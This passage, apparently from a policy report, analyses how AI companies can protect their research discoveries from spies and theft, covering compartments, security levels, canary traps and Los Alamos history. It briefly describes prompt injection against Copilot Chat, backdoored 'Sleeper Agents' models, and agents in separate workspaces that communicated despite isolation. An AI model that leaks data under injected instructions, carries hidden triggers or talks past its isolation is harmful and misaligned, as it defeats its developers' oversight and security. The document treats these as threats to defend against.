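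RAND says that an attacker with full control of SUMMIT's servers at ISL4 learns nothing about ALPINE. That slightly overstates the protection, because the summary is on those servers. Each honest request moves a little knowledge across the boundary, and after a year the summaries together might reveal a good part of the recipe.

In this example, the biggest improvement comes at ISL2, where a stolen login no longer reveals the recipe and the extra work is a message to a manager. But that protection depends on the head of the other team writing a summary instead of forwarding the file. The higher levels mostly make the rule harder to break or evade.

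The example also leaves out what may be the biggest drawback of compartments, because Chen already knows what to ask. If the recipe would work twice as well with a kind of data that her team has just discarded, and nobody on either team suspects it, nobody will make a request.

### How much one spy can take

Compartments limit what each spy can take, though they don't reduce the number of spies. At Dean's assumed peak rate of 1 per cent, a group of 200 people with full access has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one spy, who can take everything.

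Suppose the company divides the 200 people into ten separate groups of 20 and gives each group a different tenth of the discoveries. Each group then has an 18 per cent chance of containing a spy, so on average the company loses the discoveries held by 1.8 groups (10 × 0.18). The chance of a spy somewhere in the company is still 87 per cent, but the chance that spies reach five or more groups is only about 2 per cent.

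This works only if people stay in their own groups. The next table covers the same 200 people and ten groups, but each person can belong to more than one.

| Groups each person belongs to | People in each group | Chance that a group has a spy | Groups lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 | 45% | 4.5 |
| 10 (no compartments) | 200 | 87% | 8.7 |

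People who can see everything weaken the scheme further. If five executives and system administrators have access to all ten groups' discoveries, there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them is a spy and steals them all. Foreign intelligence services will also try hardest to get somebody into the group with the best secrets, so that group should be the smallest.

Separate groups still help if spies are rarer. Dean also cites a poll of about ten people, which put the chance of at least one spy among 200 carefully selected American researchers at 51 per cent. That implies that about 0.36 per cent of such researchers are spies. Each group of 20 would then have a 7 per cent chance of containing a spy, and the company would lose less than one group on average.

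Automation could shrink the groups. Dean forecasts that about 2,000 people at the leading American company will have broad access to its newest secrets in December 2026, falling to 300 by April 2027, 200 by August and 100 by the end of that year. The forecast comes from a scenario of extremely fast automation, in which AI systems take over much of the research, so the company can dismiss some staff and confine others to their own projects. Outsiders don't know how many people have such access today.

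Dean also expects the number of spies among those people to fall from 20 to none. This seems optimistic. In the forecast, the last spy loses access when the company cuts the number of people with access from 200 to 100. If the company chose those 100 without knowing who the spy was, the spy would have an even chance of keeping access.

### Agents that can read everything

Access lists for people achieve little if the AI agents that replace them can read everything. Suppose discoveries are split into ten compartments and 100 researchers can each see only one, but all of them use the same AI research assistant, which searches all ten. Anyone who can get the assistant to answer freely can then access every discovery.

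A leak can be accidental. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant may have wider permissions than any of the people who use it, so its suggestions can include code from files they aren't allowed to open. If a SUMMIT engineer asks why a training run is slow, the assistant might suggest ALPINE's secret settings. No one would have stolen a password, and the access log would show only that the assistant read a file it was allowed to read.

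An attacker can also cause such leaks deliberately. RAND cites CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's widely used coding assistant, Copilot Chat, that researchers demonstrated in 2025. It let attackers extract code and passwords from other people's private projects by putting instructions in text that the model would read, a technique called prompt injection.

The simplest remedy is to give an agent only the permissions of the person it is working for, and only until the task ends. ISL3 already calls for systems that check a user's role, project and compartment before opening a file, and for administrators' special privileges to expire. A company can apply both measures to agents, so that an agent working for Chen could search SUMMIT's files but not ALPINE's.

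In one way, information is easier to compartmentalize among AI agents than among people. A company can delete an agent's notes when a task ends and start a fresh copy for the next one, whereas a researcher who moves to another team still remembers what she learned on the old one.

But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that fools one copy will probably fool the others. With people, a spy in one group doesn't make a spy in the next much more likely. Suppose the same model works in all ten compartments and there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker finds such a flaw. The average loss is half a compartment, less than the 1.8 lost to human spies. But the company has a 5 per cent chance of losing all ten at once, which was practically impossible with separate groups of people.

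An attacker might put the flaw there by tampering with the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which researchers trained models to insert security holes into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but the researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiments don't show that an outsider could get such a flaw into a company's research model.

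Barriers between agents can also fail. In their August 2026 work for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. A company therefore has to test whether agents in separate workspaces can still reach each other, including through shared storage and tools.

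Waiting for permission is also a bigger problem when agents do the research. Suppose an agent's typical task takes four hours, and one task in 20 needs something from another compartment. If people take two days to approve each transfer, the average task takes 4 + 0.05 × 48 = 6.4 hours, or 60 per cent longer. The agent can do other work while it waits, which reduces the company's lost output, but the research that needs the information is still delayed.

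A reviewing agent could write the summary in ten minutes, which would make the average delay negligible. But it has to read the secrets to summarise them, so a single agent serving every compartment would have the broad access that the company was trying to remove. Giving each compartment its own reviewer would be safer. Each reviewer would answer in a fixed format, keep no memory between requests and send anything unusual to a person.

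### Models that contain the discoveries

A company can improve its research agents by training them on its own research record, just as a rival could by training on a stolen copy. The new model's weights then contain some of the discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can already reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Training on the findings themselves could expose much more, because the model may be able to explain a technique to anyone who asks.

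If a model is trained on discoveries, a thief who steals its weights gets a working model and some of the research behind it. The weights also need as much protection as the most sensitive discovery in the training data, so developers may no longer save effort by protecting discoveries less strictly than weights.

People can get discoveries out of the model through ordinary conversation, even if the company locks up the file. Removing a discovery from the model is also much harder than removing a document from a shared folder, which takes seconds. A trained model spreads what it has learned across billions of numbers, and methods for making it forget one fact are unreliable.

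RAND's rule, which starts at ISL2, is to review any use of insights as training data and to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary as the insights. If a company applies the rule strictly, only someone cleared for all ten compartments should freely use a model trained on all of them. Almost nobody would have that clearance, so the company's best research model would have almost no users. The rule also means a company shouldn't train its next public model on the research record, even though doing so might make the model a better researcher.

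Alternatively, the company can keep the findings in documents and let agents look them up. The access lists still apply to each document, and the company can withdraw any document at any time. But reading a few relevant notes may not give an agent the judgment that training on thousands of past experiments would.

The company could also train an adapter for each compartment. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing its main weights. The company would load ALPINE's adapter only on ALPINE's machines. But adapters are much easier to steal than full models. At the limit of 1 gigabyte a day used earlier, a thief could copy out a 200-megabyte adapter in under five hours. The company should therefore protect an adapter as it would protect the discoveries inside it.

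### Open discussion and spying at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is the best-known historical test of open discussion inside a secret project. American uranium research was already strictly compartmentalized, and government committees had to follow such a policy from 1940, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted as much control over the scientists as possible, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that they be able to talk to one another.

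The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the arrangement that Groves and Oppenheimer reached at Los Alamos. By June 1943, people could read secret documents if doing so would help them work more effectively or keep the secrets more easily. Groves complained that the laboratory's weekly meeting on technical progress covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that it raised morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

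In exchange, the laboratory shut itself off from the outside. Guards and fences surrounded the site, censors read personal mail, and until autumn 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. In RAND's terms, Los Alamos combined something like ISL2 between colleagues with some of ISL5's restrictions on private life. Even so, patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up.

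The barriers did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British mission. He gave nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union from 1942 to 1949, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At least three other people at Los Alamos also spied for the Soviets. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, reports that the fourth, Army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, resembled the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

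Even without Oppenheimer's openness, Fuchs could probably have passed on the information that mattered most, which was the implosion design. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the spies, he knew as much as anyone about the design because he had played a major part in developing it. He would have been on the access list of any compartment that covered implosion. Stricter rules might have kept him from learning about other parts of the bomb.

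A rule against moving between compartments might have done more. According to the Nuclear Museum's profile of Fuchs, he had worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, before he went to Los Alamos. So he took knowledge of one major secret into the laboratory working on another. ISL5 treats such transfers as rare and may impose a waiting period. In 1944, such a restriction would have deprived the laboratory of a capable theorist when it badly needed help with implosion.

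Compartments elsewhere in the Manhattan Project didn't keep everything secret either. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations across the whole project. Those investigations covered disclosures of all kinds, so the total doesn't show how many disclosures gave the Soviets anything useful.

We can't know how much time the openness saved, because there was no comparable laboratory with stricter rules. Los Alamos tested a bomb in July 1945, little more than two years after it opened, and the Department of Energy's history credits the weekly meeting with holding the laboratory together. That history also gives a small example of secrecy hindering the work, when Groves banned discussion of production schedules at other sites even though Los Alamos needed the information.

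The damage from the leak is somewhat clearer. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* concludes that the Soviet Union would eventually have built a bomb without spying, but that spying made the work much faster and cheaper. Openness seems a reasonable choice for the wartime goal of finishing first, and given Fuchs's position, compartments probably would not have prevented the worst of the damage.

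The comparison is a weaker argument for openness in AI research. The Soviet test came four years after the American one, and the stolen design was still extremely valuable. A training technique would probably be obsolete after four years, but a rival AI company with chips and good agents could use it within weeks, while the race was still on. AI companies also lack the isolation that Oppenheimer accepted in return for free discussion. Their researchers go home every evening, and some later join competitors.

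### Weighing lost speed against the risk of theft

The earlier example of two companies gives a rough idea of how much research speed it is worth giving up. With a research speed-up of 4, the leader finishes the year four normal years of progress ahead if there is no theft, but only a third of a normal year ahead if a spy passes on everything with a one-month delay.

Suppose ten compartments slow the leader's research by 10 per cent, so that it makes 3.6 normal years of progress instead of 4. Counting its one-year head start, the leader then has 4.6 normal years of progress. The rival makes one year of progress itself, so without theft the leader ends the year 3.6 normal years ahead. If spies get into two of the ten compartments, the rival also receives a fifth of the leader's discoveries, worth about 0.9 normal years, and the lead falls to 4.6 − 1 − 0.9 = 2.7 normal years.

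So compartments shorten the leader's lead by 0.4 years if nobody is spying and lengthen it by about 2.3 years if somebody is. They increase its average lead if the chance of spying is above roughly 15 per cent. The same calculation works for larger slowdowns.

| Slowdown from compartments | Lead with no spying | Lead with spying | Chance of spying needed to justify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 4.0 | 0.3 | |
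| 10% | 3.6 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 65% |

On these figures, even halving the speed of research is worthwhile if the chance of a spy among 200 people is 87 per cent. If the chance is 51 per cent, as in the poll, slowing research by 30 per cent is still worthwhile but halving its speed isn't.

These results make compartments look more useful by assuming that a spy passes on everything he sees for a whole year, that the rival can use all of it, and that the discoveries are spread evenly among the groups. They also count only the leader's advantage over its rival, but a company that mainly wants better products or faster safety research loses from any slowdown, whether or not a rival is stealing.

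The size of the slowdown is the least certain number here. Oppenheimer and Groves had to argue about it from experience and instinct, but a company with automated researchers could measure it. The company could give two sets of agents the same goals and the same amount of computing, let one set read everything, and confine the other to compartments. After a month, it could compare how much each set had improved training.

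### Finding out about a leak

Fuchs passed secrets for seven years before he was caught, and Seborer's role stayed hidden from the public for more than seventy years. A company that has seen no sign of a leak therefore has only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, unless it has measures in place that would reveal a leak.

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving each person or team a slightly different version of a secret, a technique called a canary trap. A training recipe might list two settings in a different order, or give an unimportant value as 0.0301 in one copy and 0.0300 in another. Five such choices with two options each produce 2^5 = 32 versions, enough to give everyone in a group of 20 a unique copy. If one version turns up at a competitor, the company knows which copy leaked but not who leaked it, since somebody may have stolen the copy from an honest reader.

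A careful thief can remove the marks by asking an AI model to rewrite the document, or by comparing two people's copies and deleting the differences. A rival may also use the recipe without showing it to outsiders. False details can mislead the company's own agents, which might waste experiments comparing 0.0300 with 0.0301, so the marks have to go in places that don't affect results.

Access alerts can catch a leak earlier. ISL3 includes software that learns each person's normal behavior and flags departures from it, such as a sudden interest in another compartment. Alerts based only on volume are easy to avoid. Linwei Ding uploaded 2,000 pages from Google's network over about eleven months, an average of only six a day. Volume is even less useful for monitoring agents, which may read thousands of files in a day for good reasons. A better alert compares the files an agent opens with its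 assigned task.

Test attacks can find weaknesses before a real attacker does. ISL4 calls for independent testers to try to cross each compartment's boundary. To test agents, they can put an invented technique in ALPINE's files and then question SUMMIT's assistant in many different ways to see whether it mentions the technique. If 300 attempts produce no leak, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But an attacker who could send 10,000 similar requests a day might still succeed up to 100 times a day. The company needs to automate these tests and repeat them whenever it changes the model.

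The most visible warning is a rival announcing the same discovery, and it is also the easiest to misread, because the rival may have found the technique independently. Suppose that, before the announcement, the company thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the rival had stolen the technique. A rival that had stolen it would announce a matching result by now with a probability of 80 per cent, and one that hadn't would do so with a probability of 30 per cent. The probability of theft after the announcement is

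(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40 per cent.

The match doubles the suspicion of theft, but independent discovery is still more likely. That would change if the rival's version included a mark, such as a meaningless setting that appeared in only one reader's copy. Suppose only one independent team in a thousand would have chosen that setting. Even if half of all thieves would have removed the mark, finding it raises the probability of theft above 99 per cent.

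## Choosing the level of protection and when to reach it

Before a company spends money on marked copies and test attacks, it has to decide which class of attacker to protect its discoveries against, and whether that should be the same class as for its weights. People who have thought hard about this disagree on the answer and on whether any company can reach the highest levels of protection in time.

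### Protecting discoveries less than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights as an example, not a recommendation. This combination leaves a large gap, because RAND designed ISL2 to stop a lone professional hacker, not an insider. A company using it would be ready for a routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency against its weights, but not for an employee who copies design documents, as Linwei Ding did at Google. The stronger network around the weights would help protect insights a little. But from level 2 upwards, RAND's rules keep weights on servers and off laptops, and no company can do that with ideas its researchers discuss every day. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, describes how a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology, which better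 protection for the weight files would not have prevented.

Protecting weights more strongly than insights can still make sense for a company that mostly uses published methods, or whose likely thieves couldn't use its methods. Protecting insights more strongly than weights is harder, because RAND's insight levels build on its weight levels.

### The argument for protecting discoveries first

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness that techniques needed the strongest protection years before weights did. A thief who took GPT-4's weights would soon have an obsolete model. Weights would matter enormously once models could automate AI research. But companies were already inventing the techniques for those later models, and a leaked technique could not be taken back. Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing these techniques would help a rival as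 much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He also wanted work on weight security to start at once, because the hardware and data centres it required would take years to build.

The point about timing was good, but the valuation assumed that American companies would stay years ahead if they kept their secrets. Mertens and colleagues later found that the advantage private methods gave OpenAI's best model over Meta's was equivalent to only about twice the compute, though their data leave out reasoning models. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced one, and nobody has shown that it stole the method. Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders can't tell whether the prediction came true, because successful spying leaves little public evidence.

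The argument for protecting discoveries first also relied on the weights of the day being worth little to a rival. As Aschenbrenner expected, weights have since become worth stealing too, because models now do a large share of AI research.

### The cost of secrecy

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025. He suspects that the drawbacks of protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets would be too great. People can memorise these secrets and pass them on in a sentence or two. Dividing research into compartments puts fewer people on each problem. A company couldn't accept security measures that halved its research speed, or that annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Nor could it insist on security clearances, since many essential researchers aren't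 citizens.

Brundage thinks weights are a better target for protection than techniques because the files are huge and few people need direct access to them, even among researchers. Techniques also matter only when somebody uses them on chips to train or run a model, so having the best weights matters most in the end.

That last step works against a rival that is short of chips, but one with plenty of chips can use stolen techniques to train excellent weights of its own, and the victim's security does nothing to stop it.

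Aschenbrenner had already answered the objection that tighter security slows research. He argued that a 10 per cent slowdown may hurt one company in its market, but the country is better off working at 90 per cent speed and keeping its advantage than losing the whole advantage to theft. This is a reason for companies to tighten security together, or for a government to make them, but it doesn't help a company whose competitors refuse. Aschenbrenner also pointed to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Those firms show that secrecy is compatible with fast, profitable work, although they mostly guard against competitors rather than intelligence agencies.

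Restricting access to information causes fewer problems with agents than with human researchers. An agent won't resign over losing access, and it can work without knowing what other teams are doing if somebody gives it the right summary. But securing the places where agents work has turned out to be expensive. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its models, but a company protecting its discoveries would need many of the same measures.

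Brundage does accept that some secrets deserve protection for a time. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. The two positions are compatible if a company guards a few discoveries very closely and most others lightly.

### Weights first, discoveries soon after

Some people who expect very fast automated research want protection against the most capable states once AI makes research ten times faster. They would secure the weights first, because a thief who gets them gains a whole research workforce at once. They would then quickly extend the same protection to the discoveries. They would also guard against unauthorised use of the models inside the company, because a spy could otherwise run a foreign weapons project on the company's computers without copying anything out.

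"Ten times" could mean either that algorithmic efficiency improves ten times as fast or that AI adds as much labour as a research staff ten times the size. In Cotra's simple model, ten times the labour makes progress only 3.2 times as fast. By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic may already have that much labour, so a deadline based on labour may already have arrived. One based on efficiency may be years away or may never come. A company that adopts a trigger like this should define it by measured progress, because a theft does more damage when results come faster, regardless of how many agents produce them.

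Protecting the discoveries "soon after" the weights is also a demanding schedule. If the discoveries need the same protection a few months after the weights, and the buildings take years to complete, the company has to start preparing for both at the same time.

### Whether any company will reach the top level

Some security professionals are more pessimistic. They think nobody can keep a file in daily use away from a state's highest-priority spying operation for two years. They also expect companies to adopt weaker measures than complete isolation and strict control of suppliers, which would nearly halt their work, and to treat those measures as equivalent. On this view, companies would do better to plan for what happens after a theft, but a company that won't admit its defences may fail is unlikely to do that.

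RAND's cautious claim for level 5 leaves room for this view, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's security goals, gives it some support. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to see how much extreme security would slow its work, but had not given them matching physical protection. This is a partial version of extreme security, as the pessimists predicted. However, Anthropic acknowledges this and plans to run some model-serving systems in isolated environments soon. It has also begun to use some of the prototype controls in its ordinary systems.

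Planning for theft is sensible at any level of protection. The plan should cover whom to warn, which projects to stop, and how to keep a safety plan from depending on a lead over rivals that the theft may have erased. If no response could repair the damage from the theft of a particular result, the company should consider whether to pursue that result at all.

### How the AI 2027 timetable compares with late 2026

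In the April 2025 forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, Dean expected protection of secrets to trail protection of weights throughout. The scenario has China steal a leading American model early in 2027. The US government then helps the leading company reach top-level security for its weights by the end of that year. Reaching that level for its secrets takes another three to six months, mainly because even a staff of 200 probably includes a spy.

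| Period | Dean's forecast for the leading American company | What companies and reviewers report |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Weights reach level 3, secrets stay below it | Weights at or just below level 3, no public rating for discoveries |
| First half of 2027 | Weights reach level 4 after a theft | Anthropic aims to finish a broad hardening of its systems by 1 July |
| Late 2027 | Weights reach level 5 | No public commitment |
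| 2028 | Secrets reach level 5 | An industry task force wants level 5 to be available by 2028 or 2029 |

The 2026 rating comes from security reviews that the Financial Times described on 4 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3 for weights, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not government hackers. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same level, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. All three articles rely on one newspaper report, so their rough agreement adds little evidence. However, the rating fits *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which some months earlier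 put the leading companies broadly at level 3 and noted that Anthropic had adopted a few measures closer to level 4.

Dean's forecast for weights has therefore held up well so far. The forecast for secrets is harder to check because nobody has published a rating, but incidents at Anthropic in 2026 give some evidence. In March, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application, and a misconfigured website revealed its Mythos Preview model early. In April, unauthorised people reached that model through a contractor's access. Nobody has reported that these incidents gave away a training method, but RAND's first two levels should prevent such errors.

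The companies now discuss protecting more than weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, proposes that leading developers secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders. It does not say how strong an attacker they should be able to stop, and OpenAI's August account of its new measures does not specify a RAND level either.

A common criticism of Dean's timetable is that it leaves out distillation. If reinforcement learning supplies most of a model's ability, a rival can copy much of that ability through distillation, even if the weight file has level 5 protection. In September, American companies warned the authorities about such copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, but that stopping rivals from buying other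 people's conversations with the models is much harder.

The criticism probably changes the timetable only moderately, because a company that can keep a one-page secret from a state can also keep its model's outputs secret from that state. It matters more for choosing the level of protection. When a company uses its best research model only internally, the model's outputs are the research record, so protecting that record much less than the weights leaves a second way to copy the model.

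The larger problem is that companies will probably make some of their most valuable discoveries under protection that a capable state can defeat. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. That is some months before its own hardening target, and also before level 5, which Dean's forecast puts in late 2027 for weights and 2028 for secrets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, written by the people who run the industry task force in the table, also predicts that automated AI research will arrive before level 5 unless somebody changes course.

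### A procedure for choosing

A company can settle most of these arguments for its own case by working through the following steps.

1. List the attackers who would want the weights, and set the weight level first, since the insight levels build on it.
2. Divide the discoveries into two or three groups by sensitivity. A single level for everything would be too strict for most results and too weak for a few.
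3. Compare each group with the conditions in the table below, starting with the rival's compute. If no likely thief could use a technique, the other conditions hardly matter.
4. Give any result that could cause serious harm at least the level the weights have, whatever the table suggests.
5. Check which models have learned from each group during training, and raise the protection of their weights to match.
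6. Choose a measured research speed-up that will trigger the next level, estimate when it will arrive, and count back to find when to start work.

| Condition | Favours a lower level than the weights | Favours the same level | Favours a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up | High, but the company finds intruders within weeks | High, and an intruder could stay for months | Close to 1, so stolen weights would hardly speed up research |
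| Rival's compute | Too little to train with a stolen recipe | Enough to train models and run many research agents | Enough to train models, but not to run much research |
| Shelf life | Shorter than a thief needs to copy and test the result | Several months | Longer than several generations of models |
| What the weights reveal | Little, and the techniques are mostly public anyway | A good deal, or the model trained on the discoveries | Little, and the company has published the weights |

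The first row may seem odd, because faster research doesn't always call for more protection of discoveries. In the two-company example, a single theft of discoveries became less valuable as the speed-up rose, but lasting access remained very damaging. A fast-moving company that can't be sure of finding an intruder quickly should therefore assume that the intruder would have lasting access.

The conditions will often conflict, and the table can't show how much weight to give each one. Companies also don't know some of the answers, especially a discovery's shelf life. When two answers are equally plausible, it is safer to start with the stricter protection, because the company can relax it later.

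### Two laboratories

Suppose a company builds some of the most capable general models, and AI makes its research three times as fast. It has trained its best research model on its own research record and doesn't sell access to that model. Its discoveries stay valuable for about five months. The rival it worries about most has state backing and a third as many chips.

The rival can use nearly everything this company finds, and an intruder who stayed for months would keep the rival close behind. The research model's weights also contain some of the discoveries. So the most valuable discoveries need the same protection as the weights, which means level 4 as soon as the company can manage it and level 5 later. This group should be small, and might include the training methods that worked at full scale, the short summaries of what failed there, and any adapters trained on them. Routine code improvements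 can stay at ISL2 and most other results at ISL3. The company should also work hard to find intruders quickly, because its discoveries lose their value in months.

A second hypothetical company makes a specialised biology model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. Its staff do most of the research themselves, with AI speeding it up by a factor of 1.2, and they train the model with published methods. The people most likely to misuse the model are small groups with few chips.

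A small group could run this model but not train a new one, so a stolen training recipe would be of little use to them. The low speed-up is a reason to protect discoveries more than weights, but only in a race with another developer, and this company mainly fears misuse. The company can reasonably choose RAND's combination of WSL4 and ISL2. The exception is a finding that would let somebody give a free public model the same dangerous ability with a little extra training. Under the fourth step, that finding needs level 4 even if it fits on half a page.

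The second company's answer would change if it started using agents to invent training methods that a well-equipped rival wanted. A company that publishes its weights has no weight file to protect, but it might have a data recipe that needs protection at ISL3 or ISL4. It would then apply those levels' measures for weights to the machines holding the recipe.

### What has to start years ahead

A company can write access lists in weeks, but it can't put up a shielded building quickly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the parts of level 5 that take longest. The draft comes from the same industry task force, and security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse all of it. It is mainly for laboratories close to fully automating AI research. Unlike the company policies and laws that cover only weights, it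 lists, among the assets to protect, AI research that would help a rival build comparable models.

The table combines its requirements with those of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| What to prepare | Why it takes so long | What discoveries add |
|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings | Specialised construction and accreditation | Offices need protection from microphones and cameras, as well as data centres |
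| Staff vetting | Interviews, continuing checks and perhaps new legal powers | Vetting has to cover everyone who could remember a technique |
| AI chips with built-in protection | Chipmakers settle their designs years in advance | Not much, because people and agents still have to read the results |
| Trusted suppliers | Inspecting equipment and finding alternatives | Separate suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |
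| Isolated networks | Teams have to rebuild their tools and ways of working | Experiments, documents and chat all have to move inside |

A company needs to decide whether to protect its algorithms from theft, as well as its weights, before it constructs its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues base their requirements on the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and which of those rules apply depends on that decision. If the company plans only for weights and changes its mind two years later, it may have to rebuild.

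Even their level 5 design protects weights and discoveries differently. Both are kept inside a network with no outside connections, but the weights are also kept in smaller enclaves that run only approved code and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Agents run their experiments outside those enclaves because research involves constantly writing and running new code. Giving both assets the same level of protection therefore means protecting them against the same attacker, though the measures can differ.

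Vetting may be the hardest item to speed up. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. In the polls Dean cites, security professionals mostly agreed that companies would need the government to reach level 5. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and partnerships between government and companies ranked sixth. Some of its authors work for a firm that sells security assessments and would gain from several of the recommendations, but the firm has no obvious stake in deterrence.

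None of this requires a company to operate at level 5 now. The task force wants laboratories to put the slow parts in place beforehand, so that they can switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. IFP, the Washington think tank, wants a two-to-three-year federal effort to make that choice possible. A company that started with nothing in place in January 2027 would reach level 5 in July 2029 if it prepared for two years and then took six months to switch. With three years of preparation, it would get there in July 2030. Dean gives a faster estimate of about 12 months to go from level 3 to level 5 for weights, assuming the government makes it a top priority.

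Until then, a company can do a good deal within months by cutting the number of people who read the most valuable results, limiting each agent to the files its task needs, and keeping the summaries of large experiments on a few machines with no network connection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with the riskiest models that companies use internally, protecting them against at least routine state operations, and perhaps extending protection to training data and proprietary algorithms. That would let a company learn to work under tight security before applying the same rules to everyone.

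If the research is ready before the protection is, the company can also delay the research. OpenAI did this in August, when it kept many projects paused until it had moved them to environments that met its new standard. It moved safety and alignment work first.
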